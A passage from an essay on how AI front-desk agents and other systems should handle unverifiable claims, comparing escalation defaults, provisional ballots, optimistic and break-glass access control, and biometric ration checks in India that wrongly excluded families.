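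Let *s* be the probability that nobody answers in time, and *D* the average cost of the default. If the manager decides correctly whenever they do answer, and the cost of trying to reach them, *h*, is the same either way, escalating costs

*h* + *sD*.

If a guest has a 70 per cent chance of being genuine, refusing her costs $140 on average, accepting her costs $90 and a call costs $20.

| Chance that nobody answers | Escalate, refuse if no answer | Escalate, accept if no answer | Accept without calling |
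|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | $34 | $29 | $90 |
| 30 per cent | $62 | $47 | $90 |
| 60 per cent | $104 | $74 | $90 |
| 90 per cent | $146 | $101 | $90 |

If the agent refuses by default when the manager doesn't answer, escalating is worse than simply giving her the room once more than half of the calls go unanswered. If it accepts by default, escalating is better until about 78 per cent go unanswered. The default decides only the cases where the manager doesn't pick up, so it matters most at hotels where that happens often.

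An operator's escalation figures can hide unanswered calls. Suppose a chain's agents escalate the cases of 100 unregistered guests in a month, 70 of them genuine, and managers fail to answer 60 per cent of the calls, whoever the guest is. The chain can truthfully report that its agents escalated every case. But if the agents refuse by default when no manager answers, they will also have turned away about 42 genuine guests whose cases no human considered.

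If nobody answers, accepting this guest is the less harmful default, but it invites abuse. Impostors who learn that nobody answers at 3 a.m. will come then, and a group of them could send so many false cases that some time out before the manager can review them. The software company weighing a release without a recorded approval should almost always hold the release if nobody answers.

CHAP's "whisper" messages let an agent ask a narrow question in the middle of a task, with a set of possible answers, a deadline and an explicit default if no answer comes. The hotel's agent could ask whether to give the woman one night, the full stay or nothing. Shahid and colleagues also require that a decision to abstain or escalate be distinguishable from silence or a timeout. If a hotel kept the same distinction for its managers' replies, it could count separately the guests a manager refused and those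 it refused because no manager answered.

CHAP can't choose the right default or make a manager respond. It is still a draft, though Shahid and colleagues consider it stable enough for experiments and early pilots. Two versions of the software, in different programming languages, pass the same technical tests. Those tests show that the messages work as specified, but they don't measure whether managers who receive them make better decisions.

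The hotel could also make provisional service the default, so that the woman gets a single night if nobody answers by midnight.

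## The case for serving provisionally and checking afterwards

Defenders of provisional service argue that the hotel can give the woman a room before anyone settles her claim. An agent that refuses, guesses or escalates assumes that the claim must be settled first. But at midnight the hotel only has to decide where she sleeps tonight. It can check whether her booking is valid when the agency's office opens, and one phone call may settle it.

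There are two ways to let someone proceed before checking that they are entitled to. At American polling stations, a voter missing from the roll can mark a ballot, but officials don't count it until they have checked that she is eligible. Hospitals often delay only the check, so a doctor who lacks permission to see a patient's file can open it at once, and somebody is supposed to review the decision later. Officials check these ballots far more reliably than hospitals review these decisions.

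### Ballots that wait for the check

The Help America Vote Act of 2002 requires most American states to offer *provisional ballots*. According to Ballotpedia's *Provisional ballot laws by state*, the details vary, but a voter whose name isn't on the roll typically signs a statement that she is registered and eligible, then votes. Officials keep her ballot separate, check her registration over the following days, and count the ballot only if she qualifies.

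Charles Stewart III, who directs the Election Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called these ballots a "fail-safe method" in an article in The Independent. Saltzer's fail-safe default was to refuse when in doubt, whereas Stewart's is to let the person vote. The two are compatible because each ballot is kept in its own envelope and can't affect the result until someone opens the envelope.

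Officials must keep provisional ballots apart from the rest, because nobody can find one voter's secret ballot again once it is mixed in. In some states, when a court orders polling stations to stay open late, officials generally separate the late provisional ballots from other provisional ballots too, in case a higher court overturns the order.

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *2024 EAVS Report* (2025), based on a survey of election officials, gives the latest national figures, which are for the general election of November 2024. Voters cast 1,736,209 provisional ballots in the states that reported them. Officials counted 73.8 per cent of these, fully or in part, and rejected 25.1 per cent, while 3 per cent had some other outcome. (The shares add up to slightly more than 100 because some states did not supply every figure.) These shares imply that roughly 1.28 million people had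 a vote counted even though something about their eligibility was unresolved when they cast it, and that about 436,000 had theirs rejected.

Not all of these voters were unregistered cases in the sense used here. The most common reason for a provisional ballot, at 40.2 per cent, was that the voter did not appear on the list. A further 14.3 per cent were registered under an old name or address. But 26.2 per cent had registered that day, which some states routinely handle with provisional ballots, and 14.3 per cent had been sent a mail ballot that they didn't hand in at the polling station. The Commission reports the reasons for casting these ballots separately from the reasons for rejecting them, so the 73.8 per cent is not the share of voters missing from the list who proved to be eligible.

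Of the rejections, 52.2 per cent involved people who were not registered in the state, and another 14.2 per cent involved people who were registered there but had tried to vote in the wrong jurisdiction. About a quarter were for missing identification, unsigned or unreadable envelopes, a vote already cast or similar reasons.

The largest category may include many people who had no right to vote, but also some whose registration somebody lost. A provisional ballot is little help to people whose registration was lost, because officials check the claim against registration records that have no entry for them. It works much better when the entry exists but the poll worker missed it, or when the polling station's list was out of date. In the hotel example, serving provisionally would help a guest whose booking is under her husband's name more than one whose booking the agency never sent.

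Some states also use provisional ballots to correct their voter records. Colorado's provisional ballot form includes a voter registration form, and Alabama uses its form to update the state's list. Idaho, Minnesota and New Hampshire don't offer provisional ballots, but they let people who are missing from the list register at the polling place and vote the same day.

### How the later check decides the outcome

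A system that postpones its decisions can still be strict. Common Cause, which campaigns for easier voting, reports in *Provisional Ballots Cast in November 2024 Election* that Massachusetts rejected two-thirds of its provisional ballots on election day. The group argues that most of these votes could probably have counted if the state had allowed same-day registration. Baltimore City, by contrast, rejected 807 of 23,501 provisional ballots, or 3.4 per cent, according to the Maryland State Board of Elections' *Updated Official Provisional Voting*. The two places may have had different kinds of voters, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of their rules alone.

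The rules still matter. If someone votes in the wrong precinct, 26 states reject the whole ballot, while 20 count the votes they were entitled to cast, such as the one for president. Baltimore City accepted 7,879 ballots in part. Checking later therefore makes it possible to decide each part of a claim separately, which is harder for a clerk with people waiting in line.

Somebody also has to do the checking by a deadline. An Alabama voter who lacked identification must supply it by 5 p.m. on the Friday after the election, or her vote doesn't count. In Georgia, the registrar has three days to establish whether a voter missing from the list was registered. If the registrar can't tell by then, the ballot doesn't count. Georgia therefore refuses by default when a check is unfinished, and a voter can lose her vote because an office was slow.

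Ballots suit this design unusually well because a vote counts just as much if it is counted a few days later. A few commercial services are similar. The shop with the unlisted kettle can take it back, give the customer a receipt, and release the refund once it has traced the sale. But the hotel can't postpone a night's sleep until it has checked the booking. It can take a room off sale while it checks, which costs almost nothing on a quiet night and keeps the room available if the agency confirms the booking. That may be enough if the agency has a night line, but if its office doesn't open until nine, the woman needs the bed before anyone can finish the check.

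### Optimistic access control

Computer security has a design for cases where the person can't wait. *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (Povey, 1999) describes a hypothetical employee who comes in early with a deadline and finds that somebody has changed the printer's settings. She could fix them by editing one file, but only the system administrator may edit it, and the administrator isn't there. *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (Peisert and Bishop, 2010) makes the general point that too little access amounts to a denial of service for people trying to do their jobs.

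Povey divides users' attempted actions into legitimate ones, which the rules expressly allow; dangerous ones, which the rules expressly forbid; and questionable ones, which may be reasonable but need powers the user doesn't normally have. A default-deny system allows only legitimate actions. Under *optimistic access control*, the system also allows questionable actions, logs them, and leaves the administrator to reverse any that turn out to be unreasonable. In Amazon's cloud terminology, it keeps the explicit denies and drops the implicit ones. A hotel with this policy would admit the woman with the email but still refuse the man it barred for wrecking a room.

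Povey states that the design depends on three assumptions: users can generally be trusted, they rarely need questionable actions, and an administrator can repair the damage when one goes wrong. Povey's rules make the last assumption a requirement. The system may run a questionable action only if somebody has certified a *compensating* action that returns the data to a valid state. The user must prove who they are and have authority to use this route. The system must also keep a log that nobody can edit, with everything needed to reconstruct and reverse the action.

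To make a permissive guess, an agent needs a good estimate of *p*, the chance that the woman is genuine, whereas optimistic access requires knowing whether the action could be undone if she turned out not to be. The hotel can work that out in advance for each kind of action, without knowing anything about her. It still needs a rough idea of how many impostors to expect, because undoing actions costs money.

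Povey built a prototype called tudo for Unix. Before a program changes a file, tudo saves a copy in a protected area so that the administrator can later restore the original. If a program has created a file, tudo can delete it, and if a program has renamed one, tudo can restore the old name. Deletions are harder to handle because keeping a copy of every deleted file could fill the disk, so Povey advises administrators to rely on ordinary backups where they can.

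The most instructive weakness is that restoring a file doesn't restore everything that depended on it. If a user loosens the permissions on the file that controls passwords, tudo can tighten them again, but the administrator can never be sure what the user did while they were loose. Povey also left network messages for future work, because it wasn't clear what would count as undoing one.

Povey recommended optimistic access only for some settings. In accounting systems, the risk of fraud outweighs the benefit, so strict advance checks are better. Health care, where people work together under time pressure, is a more promising setting. Povey expected many organisations to use both approaches.

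### Justifying the action afterwards

*Audit-based Compliance Control (AC2) for EHR Systems*, by Dekker, den Hartog and Etalle, describes a system for hospitals' electronic health records (EHRs) that checks only a user's identity and basic authorisations in advance. If an auditor asks, the system checks afterwards whether the user followed the detailed rules.

In the paper's example, a patient called Alice arrives ill while her usual doctor is off duty. Another doctor, Diana, reads and updates her file, and a nurse gives her medicine on Diana's spoken instruction. Neither has the formal permission hospital policy requires. Half an hour later, when Alice feels better, she accepts Diana as her doctor. At the end of the shift, Diana records her authorisation for the nurse. An auditor can later ask each of them to justify what they did, and they must answer with a formal proof built from entries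 in their logs. One program helps users with the hard task of finding such a proof, and a much simpler one checks it.

The example goes well partly because Alice agrees. If she had objected, Diana would already have read her file. Dekker and colleagues accept that their system does not prevent misuse, and they consider it unsuitable where security must be as strong as in military systems. They also require that users be people who will not vanish after doing something wrong, a condition that Povey's compensating actions don't cover. Organisations usually secure this with a bail sum or a binding agreement such as an employment contract.

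A doctor can be held accountable afterwards, but a hotel guest usually can't, since she could leave by morning. The hotel can place a hold on her payment card, which serves as bail, and copy her passport so that it can pursue her later. The agent can't be held accountable in her place, because it has no salary to lose and the hotel can't take it to court.

### What happened when hospitals let staff break the glass

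Hospitals have long used a simpler version, an emergency override called *break-glass access*, which logs each use for later review. The doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) gives the standard defence that care is often too unpredictable for strict rules, and that in a crisis a doctor's need for information outweighs the patient's privacy.

But no compensating action can undo the reading of a file, because nobody can make a doctor forget a diagnosis. The later review can only punish misuse and discourage it, and it discourages misuse only if staff believe that someone reads the log.

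In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital system that relied heavily on such overrides. They found that staff used the override too often, and in too many parts of the organisation, for it to count as an exception. The log was too large to audit realistically for misuse, and the reasons staff gave were little help because many were stock phrases or uninformative.

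*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a later review of research on hospital security, cites a Norwegian study of access control in which about 45 per cent of users had authorised themselves, opening about half of 100,000 patient records this way. If staff override access controls this often, an auditor can't use a log of overrides to find the suspicious ones.

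Rostad and Edsberg also found that where staff had given informative reasons in the log, the hospital could use them to see what its ordinary rules were failing to allow, and so reduce the need for overrides. A hotel could do the same. If 40 guests a month need provisional rooms because of one booking website, the hotel should repair its connection to that website, after which the remaining cases may be few enough for somebody to read.

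A more recent example is My Health Record, Australia's national system of online medical summaries, which holds records for more than 23 million people. Patients can protect their record with an access code, but health workers can override it in an emergency. The law defines an emergency as either a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety where getting consent is unreasonable or impracticable, or a serious threat to public health or safety.

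The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the country's privacy regulator, looked at how clinics and pharmacies supervised the override. It surveyed 150 of each, chosen because central logs showed that they had used the override in 2022, and 272 of the 300 answered at least part of the survey. OAIC's *Handling of personal information* (2024) reports that 145 of the 222 that answered a question about their use (65 per cent) said they had not used the override that year. Only 37 gave the right number of uses.

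Fewer than 13 per cent of respondents reviewed their access logs, and more than half of those that reviewed their records had no schedule for doing so. Only 28 per cent said they made their own record of each use. When the OAIC compared these records with the central logs, all but one appeared incomplete. Even among the 89 respondents with a written policy on keeping such records, almost half kept none.

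Most of this was probably not snooping. In the survey, 65 respondents said they had used the override with the patient's consent, which may be lawful but isn't what the function is for. Some staff had used it to open their own records. Only 14 respondents, 5 per cent, gave no lawful reason. However, these are self-reports, and most respondents didn't know how often the override had been used. The central operator also receives an automatic notice of each use and can demand an explanation, so the clinics were not the only possible check.

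These overrides differ from provisional ballots largely in who suffers if nobody does the check. An unchecked ballot stays uncounted, so the voter has a reason to follow up, and officials can't finish the count until they deal with it. When a clinic fails to review an override, the doctor already has the information and the patient may never learn of the override. Nobody at the clinic is waiting for the review, so staff can easily put it off indefinitely.

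### What an agent can take back

Before an agent meets any unregistered cases, its operator can apply Povey's test to each of the agent's actions. The operator asks whether the agent can hold, limit or undo the action, and what effects would remain after it was undone.

| Action | How to make it provisional | What a later check can't reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Refund for the unlisted kettle | Take the kettle now and release the money after the check | Very little |
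| Room for the woman with the email | One night, a card hold and a key that expires | The night itself, and any damage or theft |
| Software release with no recorded approval | Release to a few users and keep the old version ready | Data that the new version has deleted or sent out |
| Password reset for an unverified caller | Restore only low-risk access until a manager confirms | Anything the caller has read or copied |
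| Telling a caller which room a guest is in | None | The caller knows |

The last row is the clearest case for refusing or escalating. Suppose a man arrives at midnight and says that his wife is already upstairs. The booking is in her name and doesn't mention him. The agent could give him a separate room for one night on much the same terms as the woman with the email. It should not give him a key to her room or even confirm that she is staying there, because he may be someone she is hiding from, and a check in the morning would come too late to protect her.

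Hospitals allow disclosure in an emergency because refusing can also do irreversible harm. A doctor who lacks a patient's allergy history might kill her. Staff who override the rule also risk their jobs and professional licences. An agent's operator should therefore compare the lasting harm each error could do. If a false acceptance would do lasting harm and a false refusal would only inconvenience someone for a night, the existence of a log does not justify proceeding.

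Small actions can also add up. One provisional room costs the hotel little, but the same agent might lend a room to a different impostor at each of 200 desks. The chain needs a limit on the total as well as on each case, and its desks need to share their logs so that nobody can use the same card or passport to get a free night in every town. Later steps can also make a provisional decision permanent. If the agent enters the woman as a confirmed guest, other software may charge the agency, award her loyalty points and delete the "unverified" note. The agent should mark the booking as provisional in a way that those systems recognise.

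An undo tool doesn't help an agent that fails to notice its mistake, so a person or another system has to check later. A chain with 200 desks that lends one room per desk per night creates 200 checks a day. At five minutes each, they would take almost 17 hours of staff time, and the example of the Australian clinics suggests that many might not get done.

Software could do much of the checking. The hotel's question has a fairly definite answer, since the agency either confirms the reference number or doesn't. A program can ask every agency at nine, close the cases that match and send the rest to a person. Dekker and colleagues proposed a similar division of labour, in which the user assembles the evidence and a simple program checks it. A hospital auditor has a much harder job, because no database records whether a doctor had a good enough reason to open a file.

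### One night for the woman with the email

The earlier cost comparison can include this option. Suppose the woman's stay is three nights at $100 each, so wrongly accepting her loses the hotel the $300. A false refusal still costs $200. If the hotel gives her one night and then checks, it pays $10 for the check and loses $100 if she is an impostor, for an average cost of $10 + (1 − *p*) × $100. A card hold that recovers the money four times in five cuts the second term to (1 − *p*) × $20.

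| Chance she is genuine | Refuse | Accept for the whole stay | One night, no card hold | One night with a card hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $10 | $285 | $105 | $29 |
| 0.30 | $60 | $210 | $80 | $24 |
| 0.60 | $120 | $120 | $50 | $18 |
| 0.80 | $160 | $60 | $30 | $14 |
| 0.95 | $190 | $15 | $15 | $11 |

Without a card hold, offering one night is cheaper than either refusing or accepting when *p* is between about 0.37 and 0.95. With the hold, the range widens to about 0.14 to 0.96. The agent can therefore be quite wrong about *p* and still choose well, which is a considerable advantage because agents estimate *p* poorly. With the hold, offering one night is also cheaper than a $20 call to a manager who always answers and is always right, if the guest is more likely than not to be genuine.

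Giving her one night is also the best default when a call goes unanswered. If there is a 70 per cent chance that she is genuine, a night without a card hold costs $40 on average. If 60 per cent of calls go unanswered, calling first costs $44 on average when the default is one night, $74 when it is the whole stay and $104 when it is refusal. Once more than half of calls go unanswered, giving her the night without calling costs less than calling first.

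All of these figures assume that the morning check takes place. Suppose the staff check only one provisional guest in eight and let the others stay on. Without a card hold, an impostor then costs the hotel $275 on average, nearly as much as if the agent had guessed. The hotel can prevent this by having the key expire at noon unless somebody confirms the booking. If staff forget the check, a genuine guest will find herself locked out and come to the desk to complain. That is unfair to her, but it happens during the day, when staff can fix it, and her complaint gives the hotel the kind of prompt that the Australian clinics lacked.

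The traveller should hear the terms before she accepts them, because she may prefer another hotel that can promise all three nights. Florida gives provisional voters written instructions for finding out whether their ballot counted and, if it didn't, why. The agent could tell her that the room is hers for tonight, how much the hotel is holding on her card, that the hotel will call the agency at nine, and that she will have an answer by noon. The hotel should call the agency itself, because a traveller with a meeting at nine could miss a deadline as easily as an Alabama voter could.

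An honest guest may be unable to provide a card hold, either because they have no card or because they don't have another $100 of credit after paying the agency. If the agent insists on a hold, it will refuse some of the people with the least money to go elsewhere. In the table, giving a guest one night costs less than refusing them if their *p* is above 0.37, even without a hold. The hotel could therefore ask for a card but let the agent accept guests with plausible claims without one, up to a fixed number of rooms each month.

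Provisional service doesn't work when the hotel is full, because the agent could only give her a room that another guest has booked, and the hotel would have to turn that guest away when he arrived at one in the morning. The agent can instead help her find a bed elsewhere and keep her claim open, so the hotel can refund the difference if the agency confirms that she was right.

The morning check may also not settle the matter. The agency might confirm that she paid but admit that it never sent the booking. The hotel would then know what happened but still have no rule for it, so a manager would have to decide whether to honour the other two nights and who should bear the cost.

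## Are wrongful refusals noticed and corrected?

Saltzer defended default-deny on the assumption that people wrongly locked out would soon complain. India's food ration system is a much better test of that assumption than any front desk, because researchers asked thousands of families what they had received and compared the answers with official records.

An Indian household with a ration card can buy subsidised grain from a local dealer. In the eastern state of Jharkhand, 86 per cent of rural households qualify, according to Scroll.in. In 2016 the state began requiring a fingerprint scan at the dealer's shop, which a machine checks against *Aadhaar*, India's national identity database. The check can work only if the household has linked an Aadhaar number, the 12-digit number given to each person in the database, to its ration card. A poor family that never linked one is an unregistered case.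 It has a right to the grain, but the machine has nothing to match its fingerprints against.

### Fingerprint checks in Jharkhand

Jharkhand introduced the machines in stages, using a lottery to decide which of 132 administrative blocks got them first. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) used this lottery as an experiment. The researchers carried out more than 14,000 household surveys, matched them to ration cards, and compared blocks that had the machines with blocks that did not yet have them. The main results had already appeared in *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India’s Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022), a review of a decade of such reforms.

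On average, the machines made no detectable difference to how much families received. They also didn't reduce *leakage*, the gap between the value a household was due and the value it got, which stayed at around 20 per cent. A fingerprint check can stop someone from collecting grain on another person's card, but a dealer can still scan the right finger and hand over too little.

Benefits fell by about 10 per cent for households that had not linked an Aadhaar number. Around 23 per cent of beneficiaries had no linked number when the checks began, so if nobody else lost anything, the overall average would have fallen by only about 2.3 per cent, which anyone watching the average could easily have missed. Families in the blocks with machines also made more wasted trips to the shop.

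In July 2017 the state added a second step called *reconciliation*. Until then it had sent each dealer a full month's grain, however much the dealer had handed out the month before. Now it deducted any grain the machine had recorded as uncollected. A dealer responsible for 100 kg a month who recorded handing out only 70 kg in July would get 70 kg in August.

This did reduce corruption. Dealers seem to have thought so too, since those in the blocks with machines expected the bribe for a dealer's licence to be 72 per cent lower in future. The value of the rice and wheat that the state sent out fell by 31 per cent in the first month. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that about 70 per cent of this fall was grain that would otherwise have leaked, and that the other 30 per cent came out of legitimate households' rations. So for every 100 rupees' worth of grain the state used to send, leakage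 fell by about 22 rupees and families lost about 9. The probability that a household got no rice or wheat at all rose by 10 percentage points.

The evidence for this second step is somewhat weaker because reconciliation began in every block at once rather than by lottery. The researchers looked for a sudden change in July 2017, checked it against ration goods that reconciliation did not cover, and compared blocks that had used the machines for longer and shorter periods.

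Much of the families' loss seems to have come from the state's decision to cut dealers' supplies by the amount of grain they held on paper. The machines had been running for eight to ten months before reconciliation started, and according to the records, dealers still had all the grain that nobody had collected in that time. Much of it had probably been sold illegally or gone bad, so even a family whose fingerprints worked could find nothing in the shops to buy. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that starting every dealer's balance at zero would have reduced leakage by less but avoided the extra exclusion.

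Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reform, whether for a single month or longer.

Some of this did come to light, and the state suspended reconciliation for a time, citing complaints from dealers and beneficiaries. It later brought the policy back with a settlement every one or two months, and the share of ration cards with a linked number rose from 77 to over 98 per cent. A defender of default-deny could fairly call that correction, but it followed a sudden loss that also hurt the dealers, who had a business to protect and probably found it easier to be heard. Families without a linked number had begun losing out months earlier, and it took a survey to measure their loss.

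### What the electronic record could not show

The shop's machine records completed transactions. Suppose a dealer receives 100 kg of grain for the month, and consider three things that might happen.

| What happens at the shop | Grain collected, according to the machine | Grain due to genuine families | Grain they receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards worth 30 kg belong to people who don't exist | 70 kg | 70 kg | 70 kg |
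| Scans fail for genuine families who are due 30 kg | 70 kg | 100 kg | 70 kg |
| Every scan works, but the dealer keeps back 20 kg | 100 kg | 100 kg | 80 kg |

The machine's total is the same in the first two cases, although the check worked perfectly in one and deprived hungry families in the other. In the third case, the record looks flawless. Sohbatiya Devi, a 68-year-old farmer, described a case like the third at a public hearing that Scroll.in covered in late 2017. She said her slip showed that she had taken two months' grain, but the dealer had given her one month's.

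An official who sees only the 70 kg has to guess which case it is, and tends to guess in the reform's favour. Muralidharan and colleagues report that officials often presented the fall in grain supplies as proof of less corruption. They find the same problem in a national claim that removing 23 million duplicates saved $2.1 billion in food subsidies. Without separate data on the real beneficiaries, nobody could tell how many of the 23 million were genuine.

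Cancelled cards raise the same problem. Vaid (2021), in *The link between India's biometric ID scheme and starvation*, reports that the authorities cancelled some 30 million official documents across India between 2013 and 2016. After a deadline for linking cards to Aadhaar, they cancelled the unlinked cards in bulk, making the closed-world assumption that these were fake. If a family with a cancelled card then stops collecting grain, the record is consistent with the family never having existed.

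Campaigners in Jharkhand's Latehar district went door to door to find out why 135 cards had been cancelled. Officially, two were cancelled as fake, three as duplicates, 26 because of a missing or faulty Aadhaar link, and six because the head of the household had died, even though in at least one of those six cases four other people still depended on the card. For 96 cards there was no explanation. The survey covered one small area, its organisers opposed the policy, and an unexplained cancellation is not necessarily wrongful, but the authorities themselves had classed only five of the 135 cards as fake or duplicate.

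A hotel's log has the same problem if the agent writes only "no reservation" when it turns away the woman with the email. If the agent also records what she claimed, such as the website's name and the reference number, somebody can check those details later.

### Official exceptions that often failed

Jharkhand did have fallbacks for establishing a claim when the normal check failed. In one, the system texted a one-time password to the beneficiary's phone. This worked only if the family had a phone, a signal and a current number correctly linked to its Aadhaar account. Muralidharan and colleagues report that few ration beneficiaries had a consistently available phone number with an accurate link.

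A fallback of this kind can work much less well in use than it appears to in planning. Suppose the fingerprint check fails for 100 families, and 70 per cent of all families have a linked phone. If the 100 are typical, 70 of them can use the password to collect their grain. But families who struggled to link a ration card will often have struggled to link a phone as well. If only 20 of the 100 have linked one, the other 80 go home without grain. In the neighbouring state of Bihar, a poor widow who lost her Aadhaar card couldn't easily recover the number, because most ways of doing so required a registered email address or phone number.

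The other fallback was a paper exemption register. Jean Drèze, an economist and activist, told Vaid that a dealer must serve a person whose biometric check fails and write their name in the register. But he said dealers received only as much grain as they could distribute according to the Aadhaar-generated records. Suppose a dealer with 100 kg gives 90 kg to families who pass the scan and 10 kg to families on the register. If the register doesn't count, next month's delivery is 90 kg. The dealer must then turn someone away, and the families on the register are the obvious choice, because serving them again would cut the following delivery too.

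An exception therefore has to be entered in whatever record determines supply. A hotel would repeat Jharkhand's mistake if its manager wrote the woman's name in a notebook but left her room for sale in the reservation system.

Officials also received conflicting instructions. At the Latehar hearing, one block official said that cancellations had followed a March 2017 order from the state's chief secretary to give no rations to anyone without Aadhaar. The district's food supply officer said her administration was trying to carry out a state instruction to keep serving such people through a separate register. But she also told the hearing that nobody could get rations without Aadhaar because "the software will not allow it".

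### The reported starvation deaths

In 2017 Koili Devi's 11-year-old daughter died in the Indian state of Jharkhand. Devi says the girl starved because the family had lost its rations after failing to link its ration card to Aadhaar. Local authorities say the girl died of malaria. By the end of that year, according to Scroll.in, at least four people in the state had reportedly starved to death after losing their rations over Aadhaar. Senior state officials denied that failures in government processes were to blame.

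The disagreement went well beyond Jharkhand. Colin Gonsalves, Devi's lawyer, told Vaid that there were tens of thousands of cases like hers and that people had died of starvation in at least 10 to 15 states. Drèze considered deaths by starvation well documented. The central government denied that many people were dying of hunger, and a minister told parliament in March 2021 to discard reports on hunger by non-governmental organisations.

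The experiment shows that legitimate households lost food they were due, on a large scale, whichever account of a particular death is right. It can't settle what caused a death, because it measured only grain. A finding of malaria would not settle that either, since a child can be both ill and starving, and hunger makes infections more dangerous.

The delay also bears on Saltzer's premise. In March 2021, more than three years after Devi's daughter died, India's Supreme Court heard her case, called the cancellation of ration cards a "serious matter" and asked the central government to respond. Gonsalves argued that the law required officials to warn a family that its card was under suspicion and then visit to check. A warning would have revealed wrongful cancellations before anyone went without food.

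### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

The same three economists had earlier studied a biometric system that did not shut people out. Between 2010 and 2012 the southern state of Andhra Pradesh introduced Smartcards, which stored fingerprints, for two cash programmes. One paid wages to rural households under a national job guarantee, and the other paid pensions to poor people who were elderly, widowed or disabled. A lottery placed 112 sub-districts in the first wave and 45 in the last, and the rest formed a buffer in between.

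Muralidharan and colleagues found that workers in the first wave waited 29 per cent less time for their wages and spent 19 per cent less time collecting them. Weekly earnings from the job scheme rose by 24 per cent while government spending on it stayed the same, which implies that corrupt intermediaries had been taking the extra money. Leakage from the job scheme fell by 12.7 percentage points, from 30.8 per cent of spending, and leakage from pensions roughly halved. J-PAL's *Improving Governance Through Biometric Authentication and Secure Payments in India*, a summary of the experiment, adds that participation in the job scheme rose 7 percentage points, from 42 per cent of households. It reports no loss of access to pensions and no evidence of harm to the very poor.

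The fallbacks in Andhra Pradesh were simple and did not depend on a network. Staff could take fingerprints on paper when a scan failed, or a trusted local official could vouch for the person. Muralidharan and colleagues think these options significantly reduced exclusion. Much of the detail about officials comes from a later survey of the state's Krishna district, in 2018 and 2019. Village revenue officers there could approve a transaction if the technology failed. About 2 per cent of beneficiaries in the district said they had lost rations because of a technology failure, but the researchers reported that staff had resolved these problems quickly. Krishna is the richest district in the state, so the arrangement may have worked better there than elsewhere.

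The whole contrast cannot be attributed to the fallbacks, because they were not randomly assigned and the two reforms differed in many other ways.

| | Andhra Pradesh | Jharkhand |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Wages and pensions in cash | Subsidised grain |
| Was the new check compulsory? | No, people without a card still got paid | Yes |
| Speed | Gradual, over three to five years | Over 90 per cent coverage within six months |
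| Who delivered the benefit | New payment agents in the village, working for banks that earned a commission on each payment | Existing ration dealers |
| Who gained from lower leakage | Workers and pensioners | The government |

Even after two years, only half of payments in the first-wave areas went through the new system, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a compulsory fingerprint check would have done there. Some of the benefits came from the new payment agents, since payments became faster even for people without a Smartcard. Leakage fell only for people who had one.

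Muralidharan and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to political priorities. Andhra Pradesh aimed to improve things for recipients, while Jharkhand, following national policy, aimed to save money. They doubt that the technology explains the contrast, because shops in Jharkhand with online and offline machines had similar results. They also doubt that weak administration explains it, because Jharkhand installed its machines faster than Andhra Pradesh. On their reading, Andhra Pradesh's generous fallbacks were one result of its government caring more about wrongful refusals, so copying them without that priority might achieve less.

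### Who is missing, and who complains

Some groups were more likely than others to be missing from Aadhaar. A survey in Jharkhand by Drèze and three colleagues, which Muralidharan and colleagues review, found that 7 per cent of households had no member with an Aadhaar number. Most were small households, such as elderly couples and widows living alone. A large national survey in 2019 found lower coverage among Muslims, Christians, historically disadvantaged castes, homeless people and third-gender people. Getting registered takes documents, travel and time, or a relative who can help, and people who lack these are also less able to contest a refusal.

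Butan Singh, a 55-year-old farmer, stopped receiving his family's 25 kg of rice a month in August 2017. Months later, he took a bus 20 km to the Latehar hearing to ask why. Hundreds of other card holders described similar problems there. Singh and his neighbours met most of Saltzer's conditions. They knew that the system had refused them, they needed the grain every month, and they told the people in charge. Even so, Singh left with only a promise that officials would look into his case.

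A wrongful refusal gets corrected only if the person refused realises it is wrong, reaches someone who has the power to fix it, and convinces them. Even if each of these four conditions is met seven times in ten, only about a quarter of wrongful refusals get corrected. Expectations also matter. In the 2019 survey, 67 per cent of people who had lost a service because of Aadhaar still said they were satisfied with it. Muralidharan and colleagues attribute this to people being used to difficulty in getting what the government owes them. Like the welfare clients Lipsky described, these people also can't go to another provider.

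Complaints can also come from people who have suffered no wrong. In Andhra Pradesh, the feedback that reached political leaders was so negative that they nearly scrapped the Smartcards. Much of it came from lower-level officials, who could no longer skim money from the job scheme and drew attention to malfunctions and inconvenience. The household surveys, in which 90 per cent of workers preferred the new system, helped save it. In Jharkhand, the activists who reported exclusion were right, but many officials thought they were ideological opponents of Aadhaar exaggerating a few bad cases.

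An operator who judges an AI agent by its complaints would face both problems. Guests who write angry reviews are the ones with time and fluent English, and some of them never had a booking. If complaints fall after the hotel introduces the agent, the agent may be making fewer mistakes, or it may be turning away people who don't complain because they don't expect anyone to listen.

In the 2019 survey, fewer people in India had lost rations because of Aadhaar problems (1.5 per cent) than for other reasons (3.2 per cent). Families were already losing welfare benefits through errors unrelated to fingerprints, and those errors were not being corrected on their own either.

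### Facial recognition in nutrition schemes

India has since extended such checks to pregnant women, new mothers and young children. They get food through *anganwadis*, local childcare and nutrition centres, whose workers record it in a government app called Poshan Tracker. Tyagi (2026) explains in *AI in Welfare Systems* that a woman must now pass a facial recognition check against her Aadhaar photograph before she receives take-home rations. For children under six, the system generally checks the mother's face. In some cases in Bihar, Jharkhand and Karnataka, a child was dropped from the welfare rolls because the software failed to match the mother to her photograph.

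According to government data cited by Tyagi, only 52.7 per cent of eligible beneficiaries had received rations by the end of 2025. The ministry has not disclosed how many of the others were children. IANS's *'Poshan Tracker' logs 8.93 crore beneficiaries, achieves nationwide coverage* (2026) gives more recent official figures of over 89.3 million people on the tracker and some 55 million who had received food for at least 15 days as of May 2026. The two sets measure different things, so the higher share in May does not prove an improvement.

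Neither gap measures false refusals. Some of the roughly 34 million people in the second gap may have received food for fewer than 15 days, moved away or chosen not to come. Others may have come for food, but a phone failed to recognise them. The published totals, like the ration records in Jharkhand, count people who got food but don't distinguish among everyone else.

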